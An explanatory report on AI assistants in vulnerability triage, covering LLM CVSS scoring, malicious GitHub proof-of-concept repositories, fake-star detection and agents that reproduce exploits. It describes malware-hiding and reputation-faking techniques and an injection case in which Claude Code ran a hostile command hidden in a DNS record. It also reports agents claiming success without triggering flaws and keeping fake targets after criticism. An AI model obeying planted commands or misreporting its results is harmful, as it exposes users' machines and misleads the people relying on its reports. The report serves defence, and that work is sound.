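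The six models often failed on the same vulnerabilities. For 28.7% of the records, all six were wrong about the effect on availability, meaning whether an attack disrupts the software. Combining their answers raised the average accuracy by only about one percentage point. The researchers conclude that the descriptions lack necessary context, such as what access an attacker needs. Part of their evidence is weak because it consists of GPT-4o's own explanations for a small sample of errors. Some of the shared errors may also come from the reference scores, since the NVD and CNAs often disagree. Longer descriptions did not noticeably improve the results, so including the relevant facts matters more than length.

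Adding the CVE number to the prompt greatly improved the scores, but only because the models recalled the published ratings. A team that tests an assistant on old vulnerabilities could mistake this recall for skill and overestimate how well the assistant will do on new ones.

*VLAI* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) describes a small model that predicts a vulnerability's severity from its description alone. Luxembourg's response centre CIRCL already uses the model on its public lookup site. It chose the correct severity level out of four for 82.8% of test records. The developers warn that a vendor could lower the predicted severity by leaving out a phrase such as "remote code execution", and they recommend using the prediction only as a provisional guide.

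An assistant that has to estimate a CVSS score should quote the sentence that supports each property, and mark the property as unknown if there isn't one. Ordinary code should then apply the formula twice, with the mildest and then the worst plausible values. Models sometimes get the arithmetic wrong. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B both gave 9.8 for a set of ratings that works out to 10.0.

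### What to show the user

An assistant can easily hide a conflict, because the model tends to follow the retrieved text without indicating that it learned something different. To avoid this, the assistant can prompt the model for a short answer before retrieving anything, then compare that answer with the documents. The prompt should allow "I don't know" as an answer.

The assistant should not count the model's memory as a source. A remembered claim has no author anyone can check, and its only date is the model's training cutoff. If the flaw is well known, the assistant should be able to find and cite a document that supports the claim. If it finds none, it should give the memory little weight.

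If a conflict remains, the assistant should give both claims, their sources and dates, and the check that would show which is correct. The last two rows of the table below are invented examples.

| One claim | The other claim | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 is critical (the model's memory, July 2026 at the latest) | MITRE rejected the record (CVE Program, 31 July 2026) | Fetch the current record by its exact number |
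| A crafted image can run code in version 1.4.1 of the image library (maintainers' advisory, 3 March) | The default build blocks the attack (blog post, 5 March) | Inspect the build settings and test that build in isolation |
| The flaw rates 9.1 because it leads to account takeover (finder's report, 10 May) | The flaw only lets an attacker change an email address (vendor's advisory, 12 May) | Test whether a password reset works after the change |

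For the image library, the assistant could write, "A blog post contradicts the maintainers about whether the default build is exposed. I found no other source for the protection it describes. I would treat the server as vulnerable until someone has checked your build."

An agent needs a stricter rule because it can act on a false claim before anyone reads its answer. Park and colleagues recommend that it seek more evidence or ask a person when its plan depends mainly on something it cannot verify. For example, an agent that finds only the blog post should not close the ticket or remove the server from the list of machines to patch. It can still prepare the update while it waits for someone to check the build.

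## Sorting public exploit repositories

A PoC run to check whether a build is exposed may not work, and it may attack the person who runs it. Based on checks of repositories' own files, researchers estimate that about 2% of exploit repositories on GitHub are malicious, and many more seem to be broken or incomplete. Those checks would have missed a campaign that became public in July 2026, which kept its harmful code in separate Python packages. An assistant should therefore inspect everything a PoC installs before anyone runs it.

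### Four kinds of repository

Whether a PoC triggers the vulnerability and whether it attacks its user are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| Kind | Triggers the vulnerability | Attacks the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Yes | No | Moritz Sanft's exploit for React2Shell, a 2025 flaw in web server software |
| Non-functional | No | No | The first public PoC for React2Shell |
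| Malicious with a fake exploit | No | Yes | The WebRAT repositories of late 2025 |
| Malicious with a working exploit | Yes | Yes | A PoC for CVE-2001-1473 with a hidden back door, whose exploit probably worked |

A PoC that fails is not necessarily fake. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight people try to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities from published PoC reports. Only 42 attempts (28%) succeeded directly. Combining several sources and using language models to fill gaps and diagnose errors fixed about 70% of the initial failures, raising the success rate to 78.7%. The main causes of failure were trouble setting up the vulnerable software and reports that left out necessary details.

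Those reports came from 13 platforms, and GitHub supplied only about 1% of the full collection, so GitHub's failure rate may differ. Still, an assistant should say that a failed PoC "did not work in this test" until it has evidence of fabrication or deceit.

### The Leiden study and its revision

The Leiden researchers downloaded their repositories in April 2022, after searching GitHub for CVE numbers from 2017 to 2021. To find harmful code, El Yadmani and colleagues used three checks:

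- **IP addresses.** An exploit's author can't know which system a user will test, so a fixed public address in the code is suspicious. The researchers compared such addresses with public blocklists, with AbuseIPDB, which collects reports of abuse, and with VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus products. HKCERT wrongly described this as a check of the publisher's own address.
- **Program files.** They looked up every Windows EXE file on VirusTotal.
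- **Encoded content.** They decoded text in hexadecimal and base64, two ways of writing any data as ordinary characters, and looked for hidden addresses and scripts.

The revised paper changed the results of every check for which both versions give a figure.

| Check | October 2022 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 2,864 on blocklists, 1,522 malicious according to VirusTotal | 22 malicious |
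| Program files | 1,398 repositories | 782 repositories |
| Encoded content | No separate figure | 41 repositories with hexadecimal, 74 with base64 |
| All malicious repositories | 4,893 | 899 |

At least 3,495 of the original 4,893 repositories had no malicious program file, so the researchers must have counted them because of addresses or encoded content. Most of the drop therefore came from those two checks. Much of the change is probably because, in the revision, the researchers reviewed by hand how the code used each address and ignored those in comments and help text.

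The checks also flagged code that was not part of a real attack. All 41 repositories with malicious hexadecimal content led back to an experiment by the security researcher Curtis Brazzell, who published booby-trapped PoCs to count how many people ran them without reading them.

However, the study could miss programs for Linux or macOS, encrypted code, and addresses that had been malicious years earlier but were no longer on any list. It also did not follow a PoC's dependencies, the outside packages that its code needs.

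### How accurate SecurePoC is

The same researchers later built a tool to help analysts decide which repositories to examine. In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) tested it on 20,423 repositories for CVEs from 2016 to 2024 (the abstract gives 20,433). This time they removed identical copies. That and other cleaning cut the 48,700 repositories they had downloaded in 2022 to 9,392, so the earlier study had mostly counted duplicates.

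SecurePoC searches a repository for IP addresses, web addresses, program files for several operating systems, and text encoded in hexadecimal or base64. It looks up the addresses and files on VirusTotal and AbuseIPDB, then shows an analyst the results. It processed 19,761 repositories in about six hours and found at least one such item in 5,874. Another 662 were too large or took too long to process.

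An experienced analyst then checked a random sample of 367 repositories in which the tool had found something, and another 100 in which it had found nothing.

| What the analyst checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Extracted items that really were addresses, program files or encoded text | 2,271 of 2,387 (95%) |
| Files and web addresses with a VirusTotal warning that were malicious | 43 of 281 (15%) |
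| Repositories with such a warning that were malicious | 33 of 101 (33%) |
| Repositories with no extracted items that were malicious | 0 of 100 |

The tool is good at extracting items, although it mistook some version numbers for IP addresses and was wrong about almost half of the hexadecimal strings. VirusTotal's warnings were much less reliable, partly because antivirus products also flag hacking tools and compiled exploits. An assistant that treated any VirusTotal warning as proof would have been wrong about two of every three repositories.

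The estimate of 2.5% comes from the same sample. The analyst confirmed malicious content in 33 of the 312 repositories that contained program files or web addresses. Applying that rate to all 4,839 such repositories gives about 508. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be between 350 and 700. El Yadmani and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because it leaves out IP addresses, encoded text and any file that VirusTotal did not flag.

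The zero in the table's last row comes from a sample of 100 repositories, so it is compatible with a true malicious rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, the nearly 14,000 repositories in which the tool found nothing would include about 400 malicious ones, almost as many as the researchers estimated among the rest.

### Where campaigns hide the harmful part

Four campaigns from 2024 to 2026 put their harmful code in different places, so each would be visible to a different check.

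| Campaign | Location of the harmful code | Visible exploit | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDAPNightmare | A program file that replaced the original Python code | Fake | A program file in a Python project |
| MUT-1244 | A build script, a PDF, an encoded string or an npm package | Fake in some repositories, probably working in others | Code that extracts commands from a PDF |
| WebRAT | A program in a password-protected archive | Fake | An exploit available only in a locked archive |
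| ChocoPoC | A compiled library in a dependency of a dependency | Not clear whether it worked | A new and unfamiliar package |

CVE-2024-49113, nicknamed LDAPNightmare, lets an attacker crash a Windows directory service. Trend Micro found a repository that appeared to be a copy (fork) of a genuine proof-of-concept exploit for it. Someone had replaced the Python files with a program called `poc.exe`. The program collected information about the user's computer, including its running processes and the contents of several folders, and uploaded it to a server. Comparing the repository with the original would have exposed the change immediately.

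Datadog Security Labs gave the name MUT-1244 to the attacker behind the 49 malicious repositories of 2024. One repository hid a back door in the middle of a 45,000-line build script, where few people would read it. The attacker stole private SSH keys and cloud access keys from victims, many of them security researchers and penetration testers. The largest theft, of more than 390,000 login details, came from a tool for checking WordPress passwords, not a PoC.

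Datadog's researchers also tried SecurePoC on the 49 repositories. It found the file with the embedded command and decoded the encoded script. It found only harmless encoded strings in the long build script, but the researchers considered this useful because the file's length would make an analyst suspicious. The published results do not cover the npm package, although a harmful dependency is the hardest of these to spot by reading the repository.

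The WebRAT campaign relied on persuasive descriptions. *From cheats to exploits*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, lists 15 repositories with neat sections on the vulnerability, affected systems, installation and mitigation. A language model probably wrote these sections. The download was a password-protected archive, with the password in the name of one of its files. It contained a broken library that served as a decoy and a program that turned off Windows Defender and installed WebRAT, which can record the screen, keystrokes and webcam. Kaspersky thought the attackers were targeting students and inexperienced professionals, since an expert would normally open such files on an isolated machine.

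### ChocoPoC and the clean exploit file

ChocoPoC was harder to detect. On 25 June 2026, a GitHub user suggested two PoCs for a Joomla plugin to YesWeHack, a company that tests clients' security. Its analysts noticed that one required an unfamiliar package, `frint`, and that its owner's account was only two weeks old. YesWeHack's *Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), written with the security company Sekoia, identifies seven repositories that delivered the same malware.

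| Published | Vulnerability | GitHub account | Harmful packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | CVE-2025-64446, FortiWeb | `lincemorado97` | `slogsec`, `logcrypt.cryptography` |
| 8 December 2025 | CVE-2025-55182, React2Shell | `lincemorado97` | `slogsec`, `logcrypt.cryptography` |
| 31 December 2025 | CVE-2025-14847, MongoBleed | `lincemorado97` | `slogsec`, `logcrypt.cryptography` |
| 29 May 2026 | CVE-2026-0257, PAN-OS | `bolubey` | `frint`, `skytext` |
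| 10 June 2026 | CVE-2026-10520, Ivanti Sentry | `ogenich` | `frint`, `skytext` |
| 16 June 2026 | CVE-2026-50751, Check Point VPN | `bolubey` | `frint`, `skytext` |
| 24 June 2026 | CVE-2026-48908, Joomla SP Page Builder | `ogenich` | `frint`, `skytext` |

YesWeHack dates the Check Point repository to June 2025, but this must be a typing error, because the CVE number is from 2026.

Reading the exploit file finds nothing because the harmful code is not in it. In the 2026 repositories, the attack worked like this:

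1. The PoC's list of required packages included `frint`, which in turn required `skytext`. Python's installer, pip, fetched both.
2. When the user ran the exploit, Python loaded a compiled library from `skytext`, which claimed to provide colours for terminal text.
3. The library looked at the names of the files Python had loaded, and continued only if one of them was `exploit_poc.py`.
4. It then unpacked several hidden scripts and arranged for one of them to run whenever Python started.
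5. That script downloaded the main malware from Mapbox, a legitimate mapping service, so the traffic looked ordinary.

The malware could steal browser passwords and files and run any command the attacker sent. Because of the check in step 3, the common precaution of testing `skytext` alone in a sandbox would have shown no harmful behaviour. VirusTotal reported no detections for it either. YesWeHack found the malware by decompiling the library (reconstructing readable code from the compiled file).

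The package `skytext` had about 2,400 downloads. Not every download means a victim, since people and automated services also download packages without running them. But downloads rose when new vulnerabilities and their PoCs appeared. One rise, on 5 May 2026, came before any of the known `skytext` repositories appeared, and YesWeHack suspects an earlier wave that nobody has found.

The malware also spread beyond GitHub. In March 2026, a Chinese researcher reported that MDUT Extend, a tool for testing database security, contained the malicious MongoBleed PoC. Its users could be infected without visiting the original repository.

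### The React2Shell surge

The React2Shell vulnerability let attackers run commands on many web servers without logging in. Its disclosure on 3 December 2025 set off a rush to publish exploits. According to Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell)* (2025), the first public proof-of-concept exploit appeared within hours but did not work.

Davidson (2025), who discovered the vulnerability, warned in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* at 03:25 UTC on 4 December that many supposed PoCs worked only if a developer had deliberately let website visitors call dangerous functions. That would be unsafe even without React2Shell. Some publications and vulnerability databases had already linked to these PoCs, and Davidson worried that people who tested with them would conclude that a vulnerable server was safe.

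Working code became public later on 4 December, but sources disagree about whose came first. Datadog Security Labs credits Moritz Sanft. Baines (2025), in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, credits a researcher called maple3142, who published that afternoon. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirms that maple3142's exploit was public and working by 21:30 UTC. VulnCheck, where Baines works, dates Sanft's repository to 11:49 UTC in its exploit database, but Sanft may have created the repository then and added a working exploit later. An assistant should not assume that a repository's current code is as old as the repository.

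Davidson published three versions of the original exploit on 5 December. Black's *Reacting to Shells* reports that VulnCheck had found nearly 100 valid PoCs by 8 December, many of them derivative. ChocoPoC's React2Shell repository appeared that same day, when a new PoC would hardly have stood out.

By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had approved 128 GitHub exploits and blocked 127. The number blocked is not a count of malicious repositories, because it includes broken and misleading code. The approved exploits included scanners and many variations on the same few exploits, so they are not 128 independent confirmations.

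VulnCheck sells curated exploit data, which gives it a reason to emphasise how bad the uncurated supply is. It publishes its approved list for free, so outsiders can check that part of its count. Trend Micro, another security vendor, reached an even harsher verdict in *CVE-2025-55182*, where it counted about 145 public PoCs and judged that most did not trigger the vulnerability. The two companies may have collected different repositories or used different standards, but both found that a PoC chosen at random during the surge was quite likely to be useless.

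### Inspecting a repository without running it

An assistant can do most of this inspection by reading files. It should not be able to install packages or run commands while reading them, because a README or a code comment could contain a prompt injection. It should also record whether the code appears safe separately from whether it appears to work. For example, it might report that it found no harmful code and that the exploit probably does not reach the vulnerability.

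1. **Origin.** The assistant should find out whether the repository is a fork and compare it with the original. It should also read the history, since El Yadmani and colleagues found that a well-known European security company had deleted a malicious program from its repository, but the program survived in someone else's fork. The assistant should record the exact version it inspected, so that nobody later runs a different one. Star counts and claims about the author need separate checks.

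2. **Files.** Every file should have an obvious purpose. The assistant should identify file types from their contents, because a name can mislead, and look closely at very long scripts and at documents that the exploit reads. If the code is available only in a locked archive, the safest choice is to find another PoC.

3. **Dependencies.** The assistant should list every required package, then the packages that those require, and continue until there are no more. For each one, it should check when the package appeared and what the exploit uses it for. It should read the package files without using pip, which can run a package's build code even when the user asks only for a download.

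4. **Install hooks.** Some packages run code during installation, before anyone starts the exploit. In Python this code is often in `setup.py`, and in npm packages it is in the install scripts listed in `package.json`. The assistant should also read build scripts and any `.pth` files, which can make Python run code every time it starts.

5. **Encoded content.** Encoded text is normal in exploits. In the revised Leiden study, 63% of the repositories contained hexadecimal text, but only 41 repositories used it maliciously. The assistant should decode the text and work out where it goes. An exploit normally sends it to the target, whereas one of MUT-1244's PoCs saved it as a script on the user's own computer and ran it there.

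6. **Compiled parts.** The assistant can look up a program or library on VirusTotal, but a warning may be a false alarm and a clean result may be wrong, as it was for `skytext`. If the source code is available, someone can build a fresh copy from it in isolation. Otherwise the file needs a specialist who can decompile it, or the team should use a PoC without compiled parts.

7. **Fit with the patch.** The exploit should depend on behaviour that the official fix changed. For React2Shell, the essential change was to how the server checked whether a property really belonged to the data a visitor had sent. Trend Micro shows how the working exploits got around the old check. However, a patch may also contain unrelated changes. Miggo's *Red herrings and AI slop* blames many of the early mistakes on the React patch, which mixed the real fix into about 700 lines of changes and led researchers to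 suspicious-looking code that was never exploitable. The assistant should therefore trace the exploit's input all the way to the faulty check. It should also reject any PoC that works only against a demonstration server with an extra hole that the real product does not have.

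## Judging the reputation of an exploit's author and repository

Inspecting an exploit and everything it installs takes time, so people often choose one by its reputation. Stars, forks and an impressive profile are weak evidence that the code is safe, because attackers can buy, copy or invent them. A link from the established website of the person who found the vulnerability is much harder to fake. An assistant can use reputation to decide which repository to inspect first, but it still has to inspect the code.

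### Common signals and how to fake them

| Signal | Why people trust it | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Stars, GitHub's version of "likes" | Many users seem to approve of the code | Buy them in batches or trade them with other users |
| Forks | Other people seem to be using the code | Buy them, or make copies from accounts the attacker controls |
| Account age | Malicious accounts are often new | Take over an older account |
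| Commit history, the record of changes | The project looks active and has known contributors | Make trivial changes automatically and list a famous developer as co-author |
| Followers and profile statistics | The author seems respected | Follow the account from other fake accounts, or display somebody else's statistics |
| A known name or employer | The author has a reputation to lose | Copy a real person's photograph or invent a company |
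| A link from a vulnerability database | Someone seems to have reviewed the code | Put the CVE number in the repository's name |

GitHub stars are easy to buy. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026) report that a Google search finds about a dozen sellers, who often require a minimum order of 50 stars. Some of the accounts in the study did nearly nothing but star and fork repositories, probably because some merchants sell both stars and forks.

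Genuine forks can mislead too. Dark Reading's *Linux Hacker Exploits Researchers With Fake PoCs Posted to GitHub* describes two repositories that copied real PoCs and added hidden Linux malware. They already had 25 and 20 forks when the security company Uptycs exposed them. Some of those forks may have come from victims, so a fork doesn't mean that anyone checked the code.

*Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains how to fake a commit history. An attacker can make a repository look well maintained by having GitHub's automation service change a log file repeatedly. An attacker who knows a famous developer's email address can also name that person as a commit's co-author, and GitHub does not notify the developer. The researchers' detector for these and other kinds of abuse scored over 89% on every measure, but they tested it on a balanced set of 392 examples. Abuse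 is probably much rarer among ordinary repositories, so a larger share of the detector's warnings would be false alarms.

Links and recommendations may come from people or programs that never examined the code. YesWeHack found two of the ChocoPoC repositories by searching PoC-in-GitHub, an index of exploit repositories. The GitHub user who suggested another repository to the company was probably unaware of the malware.

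### How researchers detect suspicious stars

He and colleagues built a tool called StarScout and applied it to public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which included 326 million stars. It looks for two patterns:

- **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never does anything else. StarScout counts these stars only in repositories with at least 50 suspicious ones.
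- **Lockstep.** At least 50 accounts star the same group of at least 10 repositories, and each repository receives stars from at least half of those accounts within 30 days. This can happen when a seller uses the same accounts for several customers and has promised fast delivery.

StarScout found about 6.0 million suspicious stars, 4.93 million from the lockstep pattern and 1.06 million from low activity. Some went to popular projects that probably had not paid for them, since fake accounts may star famous repositories to look normal. The researchers therefore kept a repository only if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 suspicious stars and these made up more than half of that month's total. Suspicious stars also had to exceed 10% of all the stars the repository had ever received.

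| | Before the filter | After the filter | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious stars | 6.0 million | 3.81 million | |
| Repositories | 26,254 | 18,617 | 10,000 |
| Repositories since deleted | 70% | 90% | 5% |
| Accounts since deleted | 19% | 57% | 4% |

The paper's introduction gives the six million stars alongside the 18,617 repositories, although the two figures come from different stages.

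To estimate how much StarScout missed, the researchers tested it on the Stargazer Ghost Network, a known malware operation that used fake stars. It found 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of the accounts. False alarms were harder to measure, because outsiders can't tell for sure whether a star is fake. The researchers compared deletion rates instead, reasoning that GitHub removes fraudulent repositories and accounts. The high rates suggest that StarScout mostly flagged the right repositories, but GitHub may have deleted many of them for malware or piracy rather than fake stars. Even if 99% of its flags were correct, StarScout would have wrongly flagged nearly 190 repositories.

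One repository it flagged had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspicious. The description suggested a blockchain application, but the code ran a hidden script that stole cryptocurrency. A warning in the repository's issue tracker, presumably posted by a victim, was far more informative than the star count.

Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, so the study does not show how often attackers buy stars for exploits. StarScout would also miss a purchase of 20 stars, which can be enough to make an exploit stand out.

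Fake stars attract some real ones at first. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with about 0.07% more real stars the next month, a fifth of the effect of the same increase in real stars. The effect became negative after two months, but this hardly matters to most attackers, because about 84% of the repositories left after the filter were active for less than ten days.

Outsiders now have less information for checking a repository's stars. In June 2026, GitHub's *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026) announced that only a repository's administrators and collaborators would be able to see who had starred it, because spammers were misusing the lists. Tianzhou's *GitHub Has Restricted Access to Star Data* (2026) describes how this broke a site that charts repositories' popularity. That site's problem ended in September, when GitHub began providing daily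 star counts without names (GitHub, *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data*, 2026). An assistant can therefore see a sudden jump in stars, but it can't use GitHub's lists to check whether the accounts behind the jump are new or act together.

### Invented experts and stolen identities

In May 2023, VulnCheck reported a malicious repository that claimed to offer an exploit for an unknown flaw in the messaging app Signal. GitHub removed it, and the next day an almost identical repository appeared for WhatsApp. Baines reports in *Fake Security Researcher GitHub Repositories Deliver Malicious Implant* that the attacker later invented a company called High Sierra Cyber Security, with seven GitHub accounts and four Twitter accounts for its supposed researchers. One profile had a photograph, followers and a link to the company's website. The link was dead, and VulnCheck recognised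 the person in the photograph as an employee of Rapid7, a real security company.

The malware was much cruder than the disguise. The exploit file openly downloaded a program and ran it. On VirusTotal, 43 of 71 antivirus products detected the Windows version, but only 3 of 62 detected the Linux version. Someone who looked only at the profile might have trusted the exploit, but they could have spotted the attack by reading the short exploit file.

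The MUT-1244 campaign of 2024 used dozens of fake accounts that often starred and forked each other's repositories. Most of the accounts were created in October or November that year and had AI-generated profile pictures, according to Datadog Security Labs. A reverse image search may expose a copied photograph, but it's unlikely to find a match for a newly generated picture.

The attackers behind two newer campaigns relied less on invented experts. WebRAT's operators, who had previously targeted people looking for game cheats, relied on polished exploit descriptions, according to ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025).

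The ChocoPoC attacker used stolen identities. Commits in five of the seven repositories carried email addresses that apparently belonged to two students, one Indonesian and one Turkish. The attacker published the harmful packages `frint` and `skytext` under two other addresses. YesWeHack found login details for two of these four addresses in databases of leaked passwords. One of the GitHub accounts was two weeks old, so the attacker probably opened new accounts with stolen addresses instead of taking over established ones. A university address in a commit history is therefore weak evidence of who wrote the code.

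### Using popularity to rank vulnerabilities

Popularity is more useful for estimating which vulnerabilities attackers exploit. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) proposes the GitHub Popularity Metric (GPM), which counts the users who have created, starred or forked a repository about a given CVE. Each user counts once per CVE, no matter how many of its repositories they starred. The main analysis used only repositories that mentioned a single CVE number.

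They compared the scores with a list of 4,610 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. A threshold of 12 users gave the best results.

| | All CVEs with a repository | CVEs with at least 12 users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of CVEs | 7,978 | 2,012 |
| Known to be exploited | 1,398 (18%) | 873 (43%) |

A score of 12 or more is a useful warning, but only 43% of the vulnerabilities it flags are known to have been exploited. Among exploited vulnerabilities with a GitHub repository, the metric flagged 62%. The paper combines these two shares into an F1 score of about 0.51. But the metric flagged only 19% of all 4,610 exploited vulnerabilities, and using that share instead would lower F1 to 0.26. A low score is therefore no reason to delay a patch, particularly as only about 2.5% of all CVEs have a suitable repository.

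Akhoundali and colleagues call the metric predictive because interest usually peaked before CISA added a vulnerability to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Interactions averaged 176 in the busiest 30 days before the listing and 14 in the busiest 30 days afterwards. However, they included only vulnerabilities that had attracted interest shortly before the listing, which makes this result more likely. Attackers may also have started exploiting a flaw long before CISA listed it.

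The metric can also draw attention to wrongly rejected CVE records. CVE-2024-21683 had a score of 166 even though it was marked as rejected. A few days after the researchers noticed this, leaked chats showed that the Black Basta ransomware group had mentioned the vulnerability, and in March 2025 the record's status changed to published. If an assistant finds a popular exploit for a rejected record, it should look closely at why the record was rejected.

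The paper discusses manipulation only briefly, among its limitations. Counting each user once prevents a single account from inflating the score, and a higher threshold makes manipulation more expensive. But the minimum purchase is 50 stars, more than four times the threshold of 12. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could promote many unimportant vulnerabilities to waste defenders' time, and suggest that GitHub could reduce this with stricter account checks.

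A sudden jump in users does not prove fraud. In the two days after Red Hat disclosed CVE-2021-4034, a serious Linux flaw, 68 repositories about it drew 2,074 users.

GitHub now hides who starred a repository, so outsiders can no longer count unique users for new stars, which makes manipulation harder to control. EPSS version 5, a widely used system that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days, already uses a modified version of the metric. It adds up stars, forks and watches without checking for repeated users, so one account can count several times. The effect on its estimates is unclear because EPSS combines hundreds of variables.

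Even without manipulation, a high score does not mean a particular repository is safe. Akhoundali and colleagues did not test the exploits or screen them for malware. When they reviewed 200 repositories by hand, they counted suspicious code and non-functional exploits as valid, because both can reflect interest in a vulnerability.

### A two-star rule for React2Shell

According to Baines, VulnCheck had approved 128 repositories in its review of React2Shell exploits by 10 December 2025. Of these, 72 had no stars and 21 had one, so someone who chose only repositories with at least two stars would discard 93 of them, or 73%.

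For React2Shell, the loss would be small. Many of the approved exploits were variations on each other, and the three most popular repositories included Sanft's exploit and Davidson's originals. Some of the others were only hours old and hadn't had much time to collect stars. The rule would do more harm for an obscure flaw, such as one in the small image library, where the only working exploit might have no stars.

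The rule would also offer little protection. A malicious repository with 50 bought stars would pass easily and rank above at least 93 of the 128 approved repositories. Baines gives no star counts for the 127 repositories that VulnCheck blocked, so the published figures don't show how many of them the rule would have removed.

### Verifying the signals that cost most to fake

A long record of work that other people accepted is harder to fake than stars or followers. In their study of fake-star campaigns, He and colleagues found that the accounts involved rarely reported problems, proposed code changes or commented. Comments alone are weak evidence, since Cheng and colleagues describe users who comment on closed discussions just to look active. An assistant should look for code changes that established projects accepted over several years, and confirm them in those projects' own records. It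 should ignore statistics shown on the author's profile, because they may be someone else's.

A link to the repository from the established website of the vulnerability's finder is probably the hardest signal to fake, because an attacker would have to break into the site or deceive its owner. The assistant should start with the software maker's advisory, which often names the finder, then go to the finder's site and follow its link to the repository. Starting from the repository is unsafe because an attacker can link it to a website they made.

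For the image library, suppose the maintainers' advisory credits a university researcher. The assistant could find the researcher's page through the university's main website, follow its link to GitHub, and check that the account name exactly matches the one hosting the exploit. It should also look for an archived copy of the page from before the vulnerability became public. A new website named after the vulnerability is much weaker evidence, since anyone can register one. If the advisory itself links to the exploit, the assistant can use that link instead.

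The assistant should then report exactly what it confirmed, for example: "The finder's university page links to this GitHub account. I have not checked whether the exploit is safe." Someone may have stolen the account since the researcher added the link. A real researcher can also publish harmful code on purpose, as Curtis Brazzell did in the experiment with booby-trapped PoCs.

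## Running exploit code to confirm a vulnerability

Once a PoC has passed inspection, an agent can run it against a test copy of the software. A run that visibly triggers the flaw is the best evidence that it is real, but agents often report success without triggering anything. A failed run is weak evidence that the flaw is absent, because the PoC may be broken. Hostile code in a PoC can also run well before the exploit starts. The agent should therefore work on a disposable machine, run the PoC against both a vulnerable and a patched copy, and use a success test that doesn't depend on the PoC.

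### The agent's loop, and where hostile code can start

The agent works through five steps and goes back whenever one of them fails. Each step gives hostile code a chance to run.

1. **Find a PoC.** The agent searches for the CVE number, downloads a repository and reads its README file. Reading runs nothing, but the README may contain a command that the agent then carries out. Opening the project in an editor can be enough on its own. EconoTimes' *SlowMist Says sol-live Terminal Command May Put Developer Data at Risk* (2026) describes a project whose settings for the editor VS Code contained a hidden command, which ran when the user started the project's terminal. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) reports a similar trick, also triggered through VS Code, in repositories that attackers had broken into.

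2. **Install what it needs.** Packages can run code during installation, so this is often the earliest point at which an ordinary malicious PoC can attack.

3. **Build a target.** The agent installs the vulnerable software and compiles whatever needs compiling. Sophos' *The strange tale of ischhfd83* describes a remote-control tool for criminals, Sakura RAT, that infected the people who compiled it. Sophos linked its supposed developer to more than a hundred other back-doored repositories, some of them posing as attack tools.

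4. **Run the exploit.** ChocoPoC's hidden dependency waited until this step.

5. **Read the result.** The agent looks at the output and decides whether the exploit worked. If it sees an error, it tries to fix it, which can be dangerous too. Researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme built a repository that contained no malicious code and hid a hostile command in a DNS record, part of the public directory that translates internet names into addresses. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran the command while trying to fix an error, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*. The command gave the researchers remote control of the computer.

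An agent that asks for permission only before it runs the exploit therefore asks too late. It should already be on an isolated machine when it installs the first package.

### How often agents reproduce a vulnerability

In the largest of these studies, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested CVE-GENIE, a system that starts from a CVE record and tries to produce a working exploit. They ran it on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, and it reproduced 428 of them (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 each. One part of the system collects the source code, the advisory and the patch, and others build the target, write the exploit and write a test for it. The system uses OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for these tasks, and a second model reviews each stage.

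Setting up the vulnerable software to run an exploit against was itself difficult. In a trial with 60 CVEs, o4-mini set up the right software for 32. The models tested for this job repeatedly made three mistakes. They built a simplified imitation when the real project would not install, they installed the newest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one, and they continued without checking that a server had started. A reviewing model could get small errors fixed, but the agent kept using an imitation even after five rounds of criticism.

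*FORGE* (2026), a paper on a related system, breaks down CVE-GENIE's 413 failures, which include 110 setup failures, 198 runs that reached a time or cost limit, and 52 other technical errors. These 360 cases are most of the failures, and they do not show whether the vulnerability exists. *FORGE* also criticises studies that record only whether a PoC worked, and cites a broader evaluation of web vulnerability reproduction that compared 20 agents on 16 dimensions.

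*Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) reports a higher success rate, with 71 of 102 CVEs reproduced. The system retrieves the pages that a CVE record links to, works out what should be true before and after an attack, and builds the target in isolated containers. GPT-4o wrote correct exploits most often of the models tried. But the researchers chose the CVEs themselves and left out some that their setup could not handle. A person had to step in for some of the 71 after the system had used up its attempts. The models sometimes refused to write exploits until the researchers worked around this, so an assistant should never report a refusal as a failed test.

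Two studies from 2026 used newer models. Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, gave 110 CVEs from CVE-GENIE's set to an inexpensive DeepSeek model. It reproduced 60 (55%) at $0.73 each, in about an hour per CVE. This is only slightly better than CVE-GENIE's 51%, and the task was easier because the researchers had kept only Linux vulnerabilities with a public PoC. The low price is more impressive. The time limit ended 34 of the 110 attempts, so a longer limit might have raised the success rate.

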